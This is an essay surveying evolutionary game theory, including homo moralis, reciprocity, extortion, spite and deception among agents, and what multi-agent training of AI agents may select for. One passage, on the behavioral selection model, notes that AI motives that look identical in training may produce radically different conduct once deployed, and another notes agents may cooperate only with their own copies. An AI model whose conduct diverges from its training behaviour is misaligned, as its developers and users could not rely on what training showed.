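# What moral dispositions multi-agent training is likely to select for

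## Selection, payoffs and moral dispositions

Multi-agent training means training AI agents alongside other agents, so that each agent's score depends partly on what the others do. Developers have used it to produce very strong players of Go, poker and StarCraft II. An agent trained this way gains skills and may also develop a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way towards others across situations. A moral disposition here is any settled way of treating the interests of others, including spite, and the term does not imply that the agent has a conscience.

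Biologists have studied for half a century which behaviours spread when successful individuals leave more copies of themselves. Economists have asked the same question about preferences for about thirty years. For example, Alger and Weibull (2012) proved in *Homo Moralis* that a partly Kantian type can be stable if individuals tend to meet others of their own type. It is much less clear how far such results apply to agents that a developer trains rather than breeds.

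### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory rests on one small game. Two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. In the version that Alger and Weibull use as an illustration, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

(Most of the literature uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 for temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and exploited cooperator. The numbers here are the same with 2 added to each, which leaves every comparison between moves as it was.)

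Defecting brings a player 7 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so it dominates cooperation, and a player can work that out from its own payoffs alone. But two players who both reason this way get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so, are called social dilemmas.

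Repetition changes the argument, though not always. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives this argument along with many doubts about the perfect rationality it assumes. Things are different if every round brings another with some fixed probability. Take a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying whatever the other player did last. Defecting once and then making peace yields 7 followed by 2, where steady cooperation yields 5 and 5. That is a gain of 2 now against a loss of 3 next round, so it stops paying once the chance of a next round reaches two in three. (Defecting for ever stops paying sooner, at one in two.)

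Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. But so are two players who always defect, and if the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for every frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but something else has to determine which equilibrium a population of agents reaches.

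### Payoff, preference and behaviour

The numbers in the table are material payoffs, the scores that determine which types spread or which parameters training reinforces. A player's preferences may differ from them. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes a loop in which individuals inherit preferences and act on them, and the payoffs from their choices determine which preferences spread. This is called the indirect evolution of preferences. A player who cares about its partner may knowingly take 5 when it could have had 7, and whether the preference behind that choice survives depends on the average payoff its carriers earn across all the partners they meet.

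Payoffs depend only on behaviour, so a process that selects on scores alone cannot distinguish between two agents that make the same moves from different motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems are after, starts from this point. It defines a "cognitive pattern" as any computation inside the AI that influences what it does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being reinforced. Several very different motivations can be equally fit by this measure. An agent might care about reward itself, want reward as a means to some later end, or have a bundle of narrow habits that happen to score well. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because motives that look identical in training can produce radically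 different conduct once the agent is in use.

### Six dispositions

The selfish type is the simplest. It maximises its own payoff, so in the one-shot game it defects.

An altruist adds some fraction of the other player's payoff to its own. If it weights the two equally, it always cooperates, because that gives the higher total (10 against 9 when the other cooperates, 9 against 6 when the other defects). In this game, an altruist that gives the other's payoff half weight cooperates with a defector (5.5 against 4.5) but defects against a cooperator (8 against 7.5), because cooperating with a defector helps the other player more and lowers its own payoff less.

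The Kantian, named after Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as one could will everyone to act, chooses the action that would earn it the most if the other player did the same. It would earn 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, so it cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. In this game it behaves just like the full altruist. The two behave differently in the stag hunt, a game in which hunting hare earns a sure 1, while hunting stag earns more than 1 if both players do it and nothing for a player who does it alone. With a partner who will hunt hare, the Kantian still hunts stag, while the altruist hunts hare because hunting stag alone helps nobody.

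Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who don't. It can't work in a single round with a stranger, because a reciprocator needs a previous round, a reputation or some view of what its partner is like. Tit for tat is the standard example, and more forgiving variants sometimes cooperate even after a defection. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, forgiveness makes these variants more stable when players make mistakes, because it stops one mistake from setting off a chain of retaliation.

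The extortionate type also needs repeated play. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix a ratio between the two players' gains, even though they depend only on the previous round. In one example, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited its partner, and never after mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 3 is three times the partner's. If the partner always cooperates, it averages about 3.91 and the extortioner about 5.73.

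The partner's 3.91 is still better than the 3 it would earn from mutual defection, so a learner that only tries to raise its own score will give in to the extortion. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against a greedier extortioner, with a ratio of five to one, and the extortioner reached its maximum score every time. But the strategy does badly against itself, because two extortioners end up in mutual defection and earn 3 each. A reply, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), objects that beating every partner does not guarantee that a strategy will spread through a population.

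Spite is an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Economists usually write it as a negative weight on the other player's payoff. With a weight of minus one half, the spiteful player defects against everyone, as the selfish player does. One could tell them apart by letting each give up 1 unit of their own payoff to destroy 3 units of the other's, which only the spiteful player would accept.

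An agent's rate of cooperation in a single game is therefore weak evidence about its dispositions. An agent may defect because it is selfish, because it is spiteful, or because it reciprocates and its partner defected. A selfish agent may also cooperate if it expects another round. There is also no agreed definition of a cooperative agent to measure against. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course for newcomers to the field, treats the formal definition as an open research problem.

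### Replacement, reinforcement and adoption

People use the word "selection" for at least three processes.

Under replacement, copies of higher-scoring agents take the place of lower-scoring ones. In a large population of nine-tenths cooperators and one-tenth defectors, who meet at random and play once, cooperators average 4.7 and defectors 6.6. Replacement favours the higher scorer at every step, so the defectors' share grows until everybody defects and scores 3, which leaves the whole population worse off.

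Population-based training brings replacement into machine learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, ran it on groups of 10 to 80 game-playing agents. In one variant it goes like this:

1. Every agent trains separately for a stretch of one to ten million steps.
2. The program ranks the agents by their recent scores.
3. An agent in the bottom fifth loses its network weights and receives those of a random agent from the top fifth, along with that agent's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which govern how training proceeds).
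4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

When population based training copies a better agent's weights, it would also copy any disposition that agent has learned. The method is also greedy. It keeps what scores best now, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can lower performance later in training. A disposition that raises an agent's score only after its partners have learned to respond to it, as reciprocity may, could be lost before then.

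Reinforcement works inside a single agent, without any agent dying. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into a probability for each action. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act, records the reward, and adjusts the network to make the actions it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time with a partner who does the same, and its cooperative moves earn 3.5 on average while its defections earn 5. Both actions are reinforced, but defection is reinforced more, and since the probabilities must add up to one, cooperation becomes rarer. The adjustment also strengthens whatever computation in the network produced the action. A benefit that arrives after the episode has ended has no effect unless the designer has included it in the reward.

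Adoption is selection by people or other agents. Developers drop one model and build on another, users switch assistants, and agents with a shared memory may copy each other's habits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens gradient descent to the growth of one organism and these outside choices to the forces that determine whether it survives and multiplies. Success here depends on what the adopter values. The Cooperative AI Foundation guesses that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their interests than one that always puts the common good first.

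These processes often occur together. Population-based training uses reinforcement in an inner loop and replacement in an outer one, and Jaderberg and colleagues point out that agents can be ranked by a different score from the one they train on. An agent can therefore learn to pursue one goal while a different measure determines whether it survives, much as in the economists' loop.

Self-play is a choice of training partners, and a developer can combine it with either reinforcement or replacement. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. The developer freezes one copy of the policy and trains another against it. Then the roles swap, or the improved version becomes the new frozen opponent, and the cycle repeats. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones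 using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a familiar weakness of this method, that the agent fits itself to one opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. Developers usually address this by keeping a pool of past versions and drawing opponents from it, choosing the harder ones more often. Similarly, an agent trained in a social dilemma with cooperative copies of itself may never have had to deal with an exploiter.

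### What might decide the winner

Which features of a training set-up decide which disposition wins? Four look important enough to test.

One factor is who meets whom, which can change whether defectors do better than cooperators even if the payoffs stay the same. A defector earns 7 from each cooperator it meets and 3 from each fellow defector. When defectors are rare but more than half of a defector's partners are also defectors, it averages less than 5 and does worse than the cooperators around it.

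Another factor is what agents can see of each other. Alger's review shows that an agent's preference can change what its partner does only if the partner can see it. A reciprocator that recognises other reciprocators can get a payoff of 5 with them and still limit a selfish player to 3. If it can't tell them apart, it has to treat both alike.

Selection also depends on whether success is absolute or relative. If each player's score is its lead over its partner, a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets −5, and everyone else gets 0. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, and a player gains by giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of its partner's. Training can also make success relative without an explicit rule to do so. Population-based training ranks its agents, so an agent able to lower its neighbours' scores could escape the bottom fifth that way instead of by raising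 its own. Agents could not affect each other's scores in the tasks Jaderberg and colleagues used, but they could if they played each other.

The last is the unit that the process varies and scores. If pairs are scored by their joint payoff, two cooperators (10) beat a mixed pair (9) and two defectors (6), so the same four payoffs that favour defection between individuals favour cooperation between pairs. The result also depends on what varies, which may be a single move, a whole network, a written prompt or the reward an agent gives itself. In some of the Atari experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues, mutation could change the weight on an internal reward. An experiment that varies only moves can show which move wins in its game, but to find out which preference wins, the experimenter has to let preferences vary and then observe what the winners do in a game they were not selected on.

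## Models with hidden preferences: why a partly Kantian type can be stable

Alger and Weibull allowed almost any preferences and worked out which would last if selection depended on payoffs and individuals could not see what their partners wanted. Earlier economists, including Ok and Vega-Redondo in 2001, had studied hidden preferences with random pairing and found that selfishness prevails. Alger and Weibull kept the hidden preferences but dropped the random pairing, and this change allows a partly Kantian type to be stable.

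### The set-up

In the model, members of a very large population meet in pairs and play a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options. A strategy can be an amount, such as how much to contribute to a shared project, or a probability, such as how often to cooperate. The material payoff to someone who plays x against a partner who plays y is π(x, y).

Each individual also has a type, which is a utility function that ranks every combination of its own strategy and its partner's. The function only has to be continuous. An individual may care about its partner, envy it, wish it harm or be attached to one move, and its preferences need not be related to the payoffs. Alger and Weibull call the selfish type homo oeconomicus.

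The population contains at most two types at any time. Nearly everybody belongs to the resident type, and a small share ε belongs to the mutant type. Individuals can't see a partner's type, but they know how likely their own type is to meet each of the two, and they choose the strategy that maximizes their own expected utility against that mixture. When both types do this at once, the population is in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The model assumes that behaviour reaches such an equilibrium much faster than the shares of the types change.

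A resident type is evolutionarily stable against a mutant if residents earn strictly more than mutants in every equilibrium, provided the mutants are rare enough. This test is demanding because a type fails it if mutants do at least as well as residents in even one equilibrium. Passing it does not show that a population starting from some other type would ever arrive at the stable one.

The last part of the model is who meets whom. The index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a resident's partner is a resident minus the probability that a mutant's partner is a resident, in the limit as the mutants' share of the population goes to zero. In that limit, the first probability goes to 1 because residents almost never meet mutants, so σ equals the probability that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

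### Homo moralis

A homo moralis with degree of morality κ chooses its strategy x to maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff the agent gets when it plays x and its partner plays y, and π(x, x) is the payoff it would get if its partner also played x. The agent is homo oeconomicus when κ is 0 and a pure Kantian, or homo kantiensis, when κ is 1.

A public-goods game illustrates the intermediate values of κ. Two players contribute to a project and benefit equally from the total. A selfish player stops contributing when one more unit would cost more than the benefit to that player alone. A homo moralis paired with its own kind multiplies that benefit by 1 + κ before comparing it with the cost. At κ = 1, it therefore counts the benefit to both players and contributes as much as a benevolent planner would want.

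Some critics think this kind of reasoning is confused, because the agent seems to act as if its own choice could make others choose the same way. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, reports that Elster traced it to "magical thinking" and that Frank called it "voodoo causation". Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, reply that homo moralis has correct expectations about what others will do. It places some value on acting in a way that would turn out well if others did the same, and this preference involves no false belief about causes.

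### Why κ = σ is stable

The theorem is that homo moralis with κ equal to σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently from it as a rare mutant. Alger and Weibull call this special case homo hamiltonensis, after the biologist William Hamilton, who explained how helpfulness between relatives can spread. The core of the proof is short:

1. Suppose the residents play x and a vanishingly rare mutant type plays y. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y) on average.
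2. That is exactly what a homo moralis with κ = σ would be maximising if it chose y against a partner who plays x.
3. If the residents are of that type, they have already done the maximising, and the answer they reached was x. No y can earn a mutant more than copying them would.
4. Payoffs change continuously with the mutants' share, so a strict disadvantage at a share of zero remains a disadvantage at small positive shares.

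The universalised payoff is what a player would earn if its partner acted as it does. A rare mutant actually earns this payoff when it meets another mutant. Residents with κ = σ give the payoff a weight equal to the probability that a mutant meets another mutant, so a mutant cannot do better than the residents.

Step 3 assumes that homo hamiltonensis has only one best reply to each strategy it might play as a resident. If it had two, a mutant could play the other and earn just as much. The theorem also excludes "behavioural alikes", types that would also play x if they were rare, because they earn the same as the residents.

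Conversely, if the residents play anything other than what homo hamiltonensis would play, a rare mutant can earn more than they do by playing some other strategy, so they are open to invasion. This result requires a rich type space, meaning that for every strategy there is a type that always prefers to play it. Otherwise, a better strategy might exist but no type would play it. The resident type must also have exactly one strategy that is a best reply to itself.

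So selfishness is unstable whenever σ is positive and homo oeconomicus would behave differently from the stable type. When one player's payoff doesn't depend on the other's choice, the two types behave alike, and selfishness is stable at any σ.

### The prisoner's dilemma again

In the game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, a player who cooperates with probability x against a partner who cooperates with probability y earns 3 − x + 4y − xy on average. If both cooperate with probability x, each earns 3 + 3x − x². Homo moralis maximises (1 − κ) times the first expression plus κ times the second. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero, and then setting y equal to x because both players are of the same type, gives a cooperation probability of (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). The type never cooperates when κ is below 1/4, where the formula is negative, and always cooperates when κ is above 2/3, where the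 formula exceeds 1.

| Degree of morality κ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4.56 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 5 |

When σ is below 1/4, a small degree of morality does not change behavior here. Homo oeconomicus defects, as homo hamiltonensis would, and a rare mutant that cooperates at all earns less.

When σ = 1/2, the stable residents cooperate with probability 2/3 and earn 4.56 on average. A rare defector averages 5.67 against residents, but half of its partners are other defectors, against whom it earns 3, so its overall average is 4.33. A rare unconditional cooperator averages 4 against residents and earns 5 against its own kind, or 4.5 overall. More generally, a mutant that cooperates with probability y earns ½(y − 2/3)² less than the residents.

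The defector loses because it often meets other defectors, and Homo moralis does nothing to hold it back. At κ = 1/2, the best reply to a partner who cooperates with probability y is to cooperate with probability 1 − y/2. Homo moralis therefore cooperates half the time with a partner sure to cooperate and every time with one sure to defect, which is close to the opposite of reciprocity. This happens because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, while the universalised payoff is the same in both cases. A partner known to be a defector would get 7 in every encounter with such a type and leave it with 2.

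If pairs began to form at random, a rare defector would earn 5.67 against the residents' 4.56 and would spread. An agent that acquired this disposition among its own copies and was then deployed among strangers would be vulnerable to defectors in the same way.

### Where σ comes from

Siblings are the classic case. Suppose each child inherits its type from one of its two parents, with equal probability and independently of its siblings. A child of a rare mutant type must have a mutant parent, and because the type is rare, the other parent is almost certainly a resident. A full sibling inherits the mutant parent's type with probability 1/2, so σ = 1/2, which is also the genetic relatedness of full siblings. For half-siblings, σ = 1/4. The inheritance can be cultural or genetic.

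Assortment can arise among unrelated people too. In their working paper, Alger and Weibull imagine business schools that each teach one set of values. Occasionally a school switches to a new set. Each new graduate partners with a schoolmate with probability p, and otherwise with a random graduate from the whole country. When the new values are rare, a schoolmate of someone who holds them always shares them, but a random graduate almost never does, so σ = p. The same reasoning applies to hunting teams in a society where a fraction of the young men move to another community after their training. In that case, σ equals the fraction who stay.

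In the later version of the paper, only some of the class takes up the new teaching. Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 do, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. For each of the 40, the probability that a given classmate shares the new values is 39/99, so σ is half of that, about 0.2.

A developer who trains agents in a large population can set σ by choosing how they are matched. If each agent plays a copy of itself in a fraction p of its games and a random member of the population in the rest, the graduates' argument gives σ = p. (In a small population without such pairing, a new variant may meet its own kind less often than others meet it, and σ can be negative.) For the theorem to apply, whole agents would also have to replace one another according to their average payoffs, and each would have to play a best reply given its own preferences. The second condition is less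 plausible than the first for a half-trained network.

### One individual, several degrees of morality

σ describes how people are matched in a particular kind of interaction, so the stable κ is also specific to that kind of interaction. Alger and Weibull note that the same person may deal with relatives, where σ is high, and trade in a large market, where it is low. The theory then predicts that this person will be highly moral in the family and nearly selfish in the market. Evolution therefore produces a κ value for each kind of interaction that the individual can tell apart.

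Visible group membership has a similar effect even if preferences stay hidden. In the school example, if people could see who came from which class, the stable κ would be 39/99 towards classmates and 0 towards everyone else. This is because new values start in one class, so a mutant's partner from another class is always a resident. Alger and Weibull suggest that language, religion and nationality might work like this, though they acknowledge that such applications may be controversial. By the same argument, agents that can tell their own copies from strangers could become partly Kantian towards the copies and stay selfish towards strangers. That would be a weaker sort of disposition than the word usually suggests, since it would not carry over from copies to strangers.

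On the other hand, κ does not depend on the payoffs. Paying people to cooperate, or fining them for defecting, changes what a homo moralis does, but it does not change the stable degree of morality as long as people keep meeting in the same way.

### Fixed behaviour, altruism and morality

Biologists often leave out preferences and let strategies evolve directly, with each individual inheriting the strategy it plays. Alger and Weibull show that the stable strategies in these models are exactly the ones homo hamiltonensis might settle on, as long as it has a unique best reply to each of them. At σ = 1/2, automata that cooperate two times in three and reasoners with κ = 1/2 are equally stable, and they can't be told apart by how they play.

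This equivalence lets us apply results about evolving strategies to rational agents with evolved preferences. But like any selection on scores, this selection does not determine the motive behind the behaviour.

Altruism, for instance, can produce the same behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two altruists who each put weight α on their partner's payoff settle on a cooperation probability of (4α − 1)/(1 + α), which is the homo moralis formula with α in place of κ. The formulas match because, in smooth games, the condition that neither player can gain by a small change in strategy is the same for both types when α = κ and both players use the same strategy. When α = κ = 1/2 and the partner cooperates with probability two-thirds, however, the altruist is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, while the homo moralis strictly prefers to cooperate with probability two-thirds.

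A Kantian can also do worse than a selfish player, both for itself and for the person it meets. In an example Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two players each choose A or B. If they make the same move, both get nothing. If their moves differ, whoever played A gets 2 and whoever played B gets 1. Homo kantiensis plays each move half the time, because that is the best single rule for everyone to follow. Suppose it visits a country where everybody plays A. It earns 1/2 on average, and the local it meets earns 1. A selfish visitor or a full altruist would play B every time, earning 1 and giving the local 2. Alger and Weibull accept that the Kantian is not "more moral" in every circumstance. It is moral in the sense that it follows a principle that doesn't depend on who or where it is.

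### A counterexample and its repair

Alger and Weibull presented their theorem as an answer to whether evolution favours moral or altruistic preferences, and critics have challenged that claim more than the mathematics.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, first challenged the theorem itself. In their game, the larger of the two contributions counts for more, and each player loses the square of its own contribution. With σ = 1/2, residents of the supposedly stable type contribute 1.5 each and earn 3.75. The invader's utility function has two equal peaks, at 1.45 and 1.55. It chooses between them with even odds and earns about 3.75124, slightly more than the residents.

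The margin is tiny, but a real mechanism produces it. Two of these mutants draw their contributions independently, so they sometimes contribute different amounts, and in this game unequal contributions are more productive. A homo moralis that evaluates each possible contribution separately misses this gain, because it imagines a partner who contributes exactly the same amount. The proposed repair is to admit only mutants with concave utility functions, which bend downwards throughout and so cannot have two separate peaks.

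The 2020 paper also identifies a gap in the treatment of behavioural alikes. In a game where only the smaller contribution counts, one such mutant contributes the same amount as the residents when its share of the population is zero. At a share of ε > 0, however small, it contributes 1 + ε while the residents contribute 1 + ε/2, and it earns ε²/4 more than they do.

In a second paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen accept that the theorem holds as stated, because the original definition of equilibrium has each type playing a single strategy from the given set. This rules out the coin-tossing mutant unless the set itself includes lotteries. Their objection now concerns cases where no equilibrium exists. The test requires residents to do better "in all equilibria", so if there are none, Homo moralis passes trivially, without any comparison of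 payoffs. Alger and Weibull anticipated this in their working paper, where they called such a case stability by "walk over" and suggested restricting the theory to concave utility functions if it became a problem.

Letting players randomise, or using a coin toss to assign them different roles, can restore the missing equilibria. Akdeniz and colleagues show that much then depends on how one extends the Kantian question to the new situation.

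Suppose the type still evaluates each action separately, by what would happen if both players took it. In one game, each player receives four times the larger of the two contributions, minus the square of its own contribution. A public coin toss decides which player has the high role and which has the low role. With σ = 1/2, homo moralis gives 2 in the high role and 1 in the low role. The 1 is wasted, and the type gives it only because it would matter if both players gave 1. These residents average 5.5. A rare altruist with α = 1/2 gives 3 in the high role and nothing in the low role, and averages 6.5, so altruists can invade. Once altruists have taken over, they average 7.5, while a rare homo moralis averages only 6.5.

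Randomising without roles gives a similar result. In the same game, homo moralis spreads its contributions evenly between 1 and 2 and earns 4.33, while a mutant that gives 0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half earns 4.75.

Alternatively, an agent of this type can ask what would happen if its partner adopted the same plan, meaning the whole lottery or the full instructions for what to do in each role. No rare mutant can out-earn this version of homo moralis. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium it can play among its own kind is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ, which removes most of the contrast with altruism.

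Altruists and homo moralis still differ in coordination games. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Altruists can stay stuck on A whatever σ is, because switching alone helps nobody. Both playing B is also an equilibrium for them, but nothing in their preferences moves them there from A. A homo moralis switches to B if its κ exceeds 1/3. If σ exceeds 1/3, a rare type that always plays B will invade a population of altruists stuck on A.

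The theory's claim about behaviour holds up best. A population that resists invasion must be playing a strategy that a rare mutant could not improve on, given how often mutants meet each other. The further claim that morality beats altruism holds in some coordination problems but fails in others once players can randomise or take turns in different roles.

### Larger groups and local rivals

In 2016, Alger and Weibull extended the theorem from pairs to groups of any fixed size, for games in which a player's payoff depends on what the others do but not on which of them does it. In a group of n, homo moralis considers n cases, ranging from none of the others acting as it does to all of them doing so. It gives a weight to its payoff in each case, and the list of weights is its morality profile. The stable profile equals the assortativity profile, which is the list of probabilities that a rare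 mutant finds no other mutants in its group, one other, and so on. For example, if groups have three members and each of a mutant's two partners is independently a mutant with probability 1/2, the stable weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The equivalence with evolving strategies also holds for these larger groups.

The analysis is harder to extend to populations that live in small groups with limited movement between them, as human ancestors probably did. Alger, Lehmann and Weibull (2018) studied how preferences evolve in such populations in *Evolution of preferences in group-structured populations*. These groups produce assortment, since neighbours tend to have got their type from the same source, but neighbours can also compete with each other.

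In the original theorem, individuals meet their own kind more often than chance but compete with the whole population. If competition is as local as the meetings, those who earn well from helpful partners compete mostly with others who earn well for the same reason. Akdeniz and colleagues point to a body of biological work on this "cancellation effect", according to which the difference between assortment in meetings and assortment in competition is what matters, and no departure from selfishness evolves when the two are equal. Population-based training that ranks all agents on one list makes competition global, which preserves the advantage of meeting one's own kind. Ranking agents separately within small groups of regular partners could remove that advantage.

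Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that the theorem explains where human morality came from. Human groups show about as much genetic differentiation as those of other primates, and people behave morally towards strangers with whom they have no assortment. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want, which is impossible under the theorem's assumptions.

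## Models with visible preferences, partner choice and deception

Partners respond to a preference they can see, so a preference that seems to reduce a model's reward at the moment of choice may make up for that loss by changing what others do.

### Preferences as commitments

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma, and the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first player cooperates, a selfish second player defects, because defecting gets them 7 points and cooperating gets them 5. If the first player knows this, they defect, and both get 3. But suppose the second player prefers to return cooperation, and the first player knows it. Then the first player cooperates, and both get 5. The second player gives up the 2 extra points they could get by defecting, but still gets 2 more than a selfish player would in the same position.

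If first players can't tell reciprocators from selfish second players, they cooperate only when more than a third of second players are reciprocators. When first players cooperate, selfish second players earn 7 and reciprocators earn 5, so the reciprocators' share falls until first players stop cooperating.

Güth and Yaari began this line of work in 1992 with a model of reciprocal behaviour in a simple game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalised it in 2007 to almost any preferences and varied how often players see each other's preferences, but kept random pairing. Wang and Wu (2026) summarise the result in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are fully visible, while selfish behaviour is robust when they are hidden. An efficient outcome here is one that gives two players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. Both results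 also hold when preferences are almost fully visible or almost fully hidden.

A reciprocator that can recognise its own kind spreads in a population of defectors. It earns 3 against a defector, as defectors do against each other, but it can earn 5 whenever it meets another reciprocator.

How clearly players see each other's preferences matters as well as how often. Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome such as mutual defection might become unstable even if players only rarely get a signal, provided that the signal fully reveals the other's preferences. Pardo's *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal leaves all strict equilibria stable, including mutual defection, however often players receive it. (In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates alone does worse.)

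### When toughness pays and when generosity does

Visibility does not always favour kindness. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, studied games in which each player chooses an amount, such as a level of output or effort. In one family of their games, a player's payoff is

(a − b · other's amount − own amount) · own amount

If a = 28 and b = 0.8, the game could describe two firms whose sales push down each other's prices. If a = 12 and b = −0.8, it could describe two partners whose efforts make each other more productive. In both cases, two selfish players each choose 10 and earn 100.

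Now give one player a weight of plus or minus one quarter on the other's payoff. The other stays selfish, and both know each other's preferences. The first player then earns:

| First player's type | Rival firms | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 | 100 |
| Altruistic (+1/4) | 94.9 | 102.9 |
| Spiteful (−1/4) | 102.8 | 95.5 |

An agent gains from aggression when others yield to it, and from generosity when others match what they get. The spiteful firm sells 11.1 units, and its rival cuts back to 9.5 because flooding the market further would be unprofitable. In the joint project, a spiteful partner cuts its effort to 8.9 and the other cuts back too, while an altruist who works harder gets more effort in return.

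If the distortion were hidden, the other player would stay at 10. The spiteful firm and the altruistic partner would each choose 11 and earn 99, slightly less than a selfish player would.

A player's payoff is nearly flat around its best choice, so making a distortion ten times smaller makes the player's direct loss about a hundred times smaller, but the other player's response only about ten times smaller. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore raises the player's payoff, unless the other player's response has no effect on it. Heifetz and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every game of this kind and almost every family of distortions. If higher-earning types always grow faster, the population will not converge on pure payoff maximisation.

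The theorem does not imply that the population gains. Heifetz and colleagues also examined overconfidence, in which players overestimate the return to their own action by a fixed amount. In their example, selection leads to a bias of b²a/(4 + 2b − b²), even when players see each other's bias with some bounded noise. This bias is about 3.6 for the rival firms and 4.4 for the joint project. Once everyone has it, each firm earns 86.7 and each partner earns 126.4, compared with 100 without the bias. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives more general conditions for where such a process ends up.

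The proof depends on actions that can vary smoothly. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect, and a slight altruist still defects, so a small distortion of preferences does not change the outcome.

Heifetz and colleagues point out that their result also covers delegation. A player can usually gain by sending an agent whose preferences differ somewhat from the player's own, as long as the other side knows what the agent wants. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate might therefore do better if the agent is visibly tougher or more generous than they are.

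### Signals, mimics and deception

Visible preferences create an opportunity for impostors. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner if others can partly read it, though he recognised that selfish people might imitate the signs. In 1990 Arthur Robson described a "secret handshake", a signal that a few newcomers send in a population of defectors and that the residents ignore. The newcomers defect against residents and cooperate with anyone who returns the signal, so they earn more than the residents and spread. But if the signal costs nothing, a later newcomer can send it and then defect, earning 7 from each agent that responds by cooperating.

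Robson and Samuelson generalized the objection in 2011, writing that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". They argued that a theory of evolving preferences is incomplete unless the signals and the reactions to them also evolve.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, took a step in that direction. Each individual in their model has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two individuals of different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the two have the same level, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

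In almost all games, a stable population must play efficiently in every match. When players can punish a partner, as they can by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, efficient play is stable only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest ratio, among the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of fooling someone at the lowest level.

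In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points. Suppose a higher level lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 per match and fools one partner in five. A deceiver gains 0.4 per match on average, less than the 0.5 it loses, so cooperation is stable (the effective cost is 2.5). If the same level fools half of all partners, the average gain rises to 1, the effective cost drops to 1, and cooperation is unstable. Mutual defection is also unstable, because no inefficient outcome can be stable, so the model then has no stable state in this game.

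This result relies heavily on the assumption that equally capable agents can see each other's preferences, which Heller and Mohlin acknowledge is critical. In the model, two highly capable deceivers see each other's preferences perfectly, so a new type can always find its own kind and cooperate with it. Equally capable AI agents might instead be opaque to one another.

### Choosing partners

People and firms can also leave their partners. In Wang and Wu's model, agents choose their partners, and each pair agrees how to play, perhaps tossing a coin to assign roles. Nobody can enforce these agreements. An outcome is stable if every agent wants to keep to its agreement and no two agents would both be strictly better off leaving their partners for each other.

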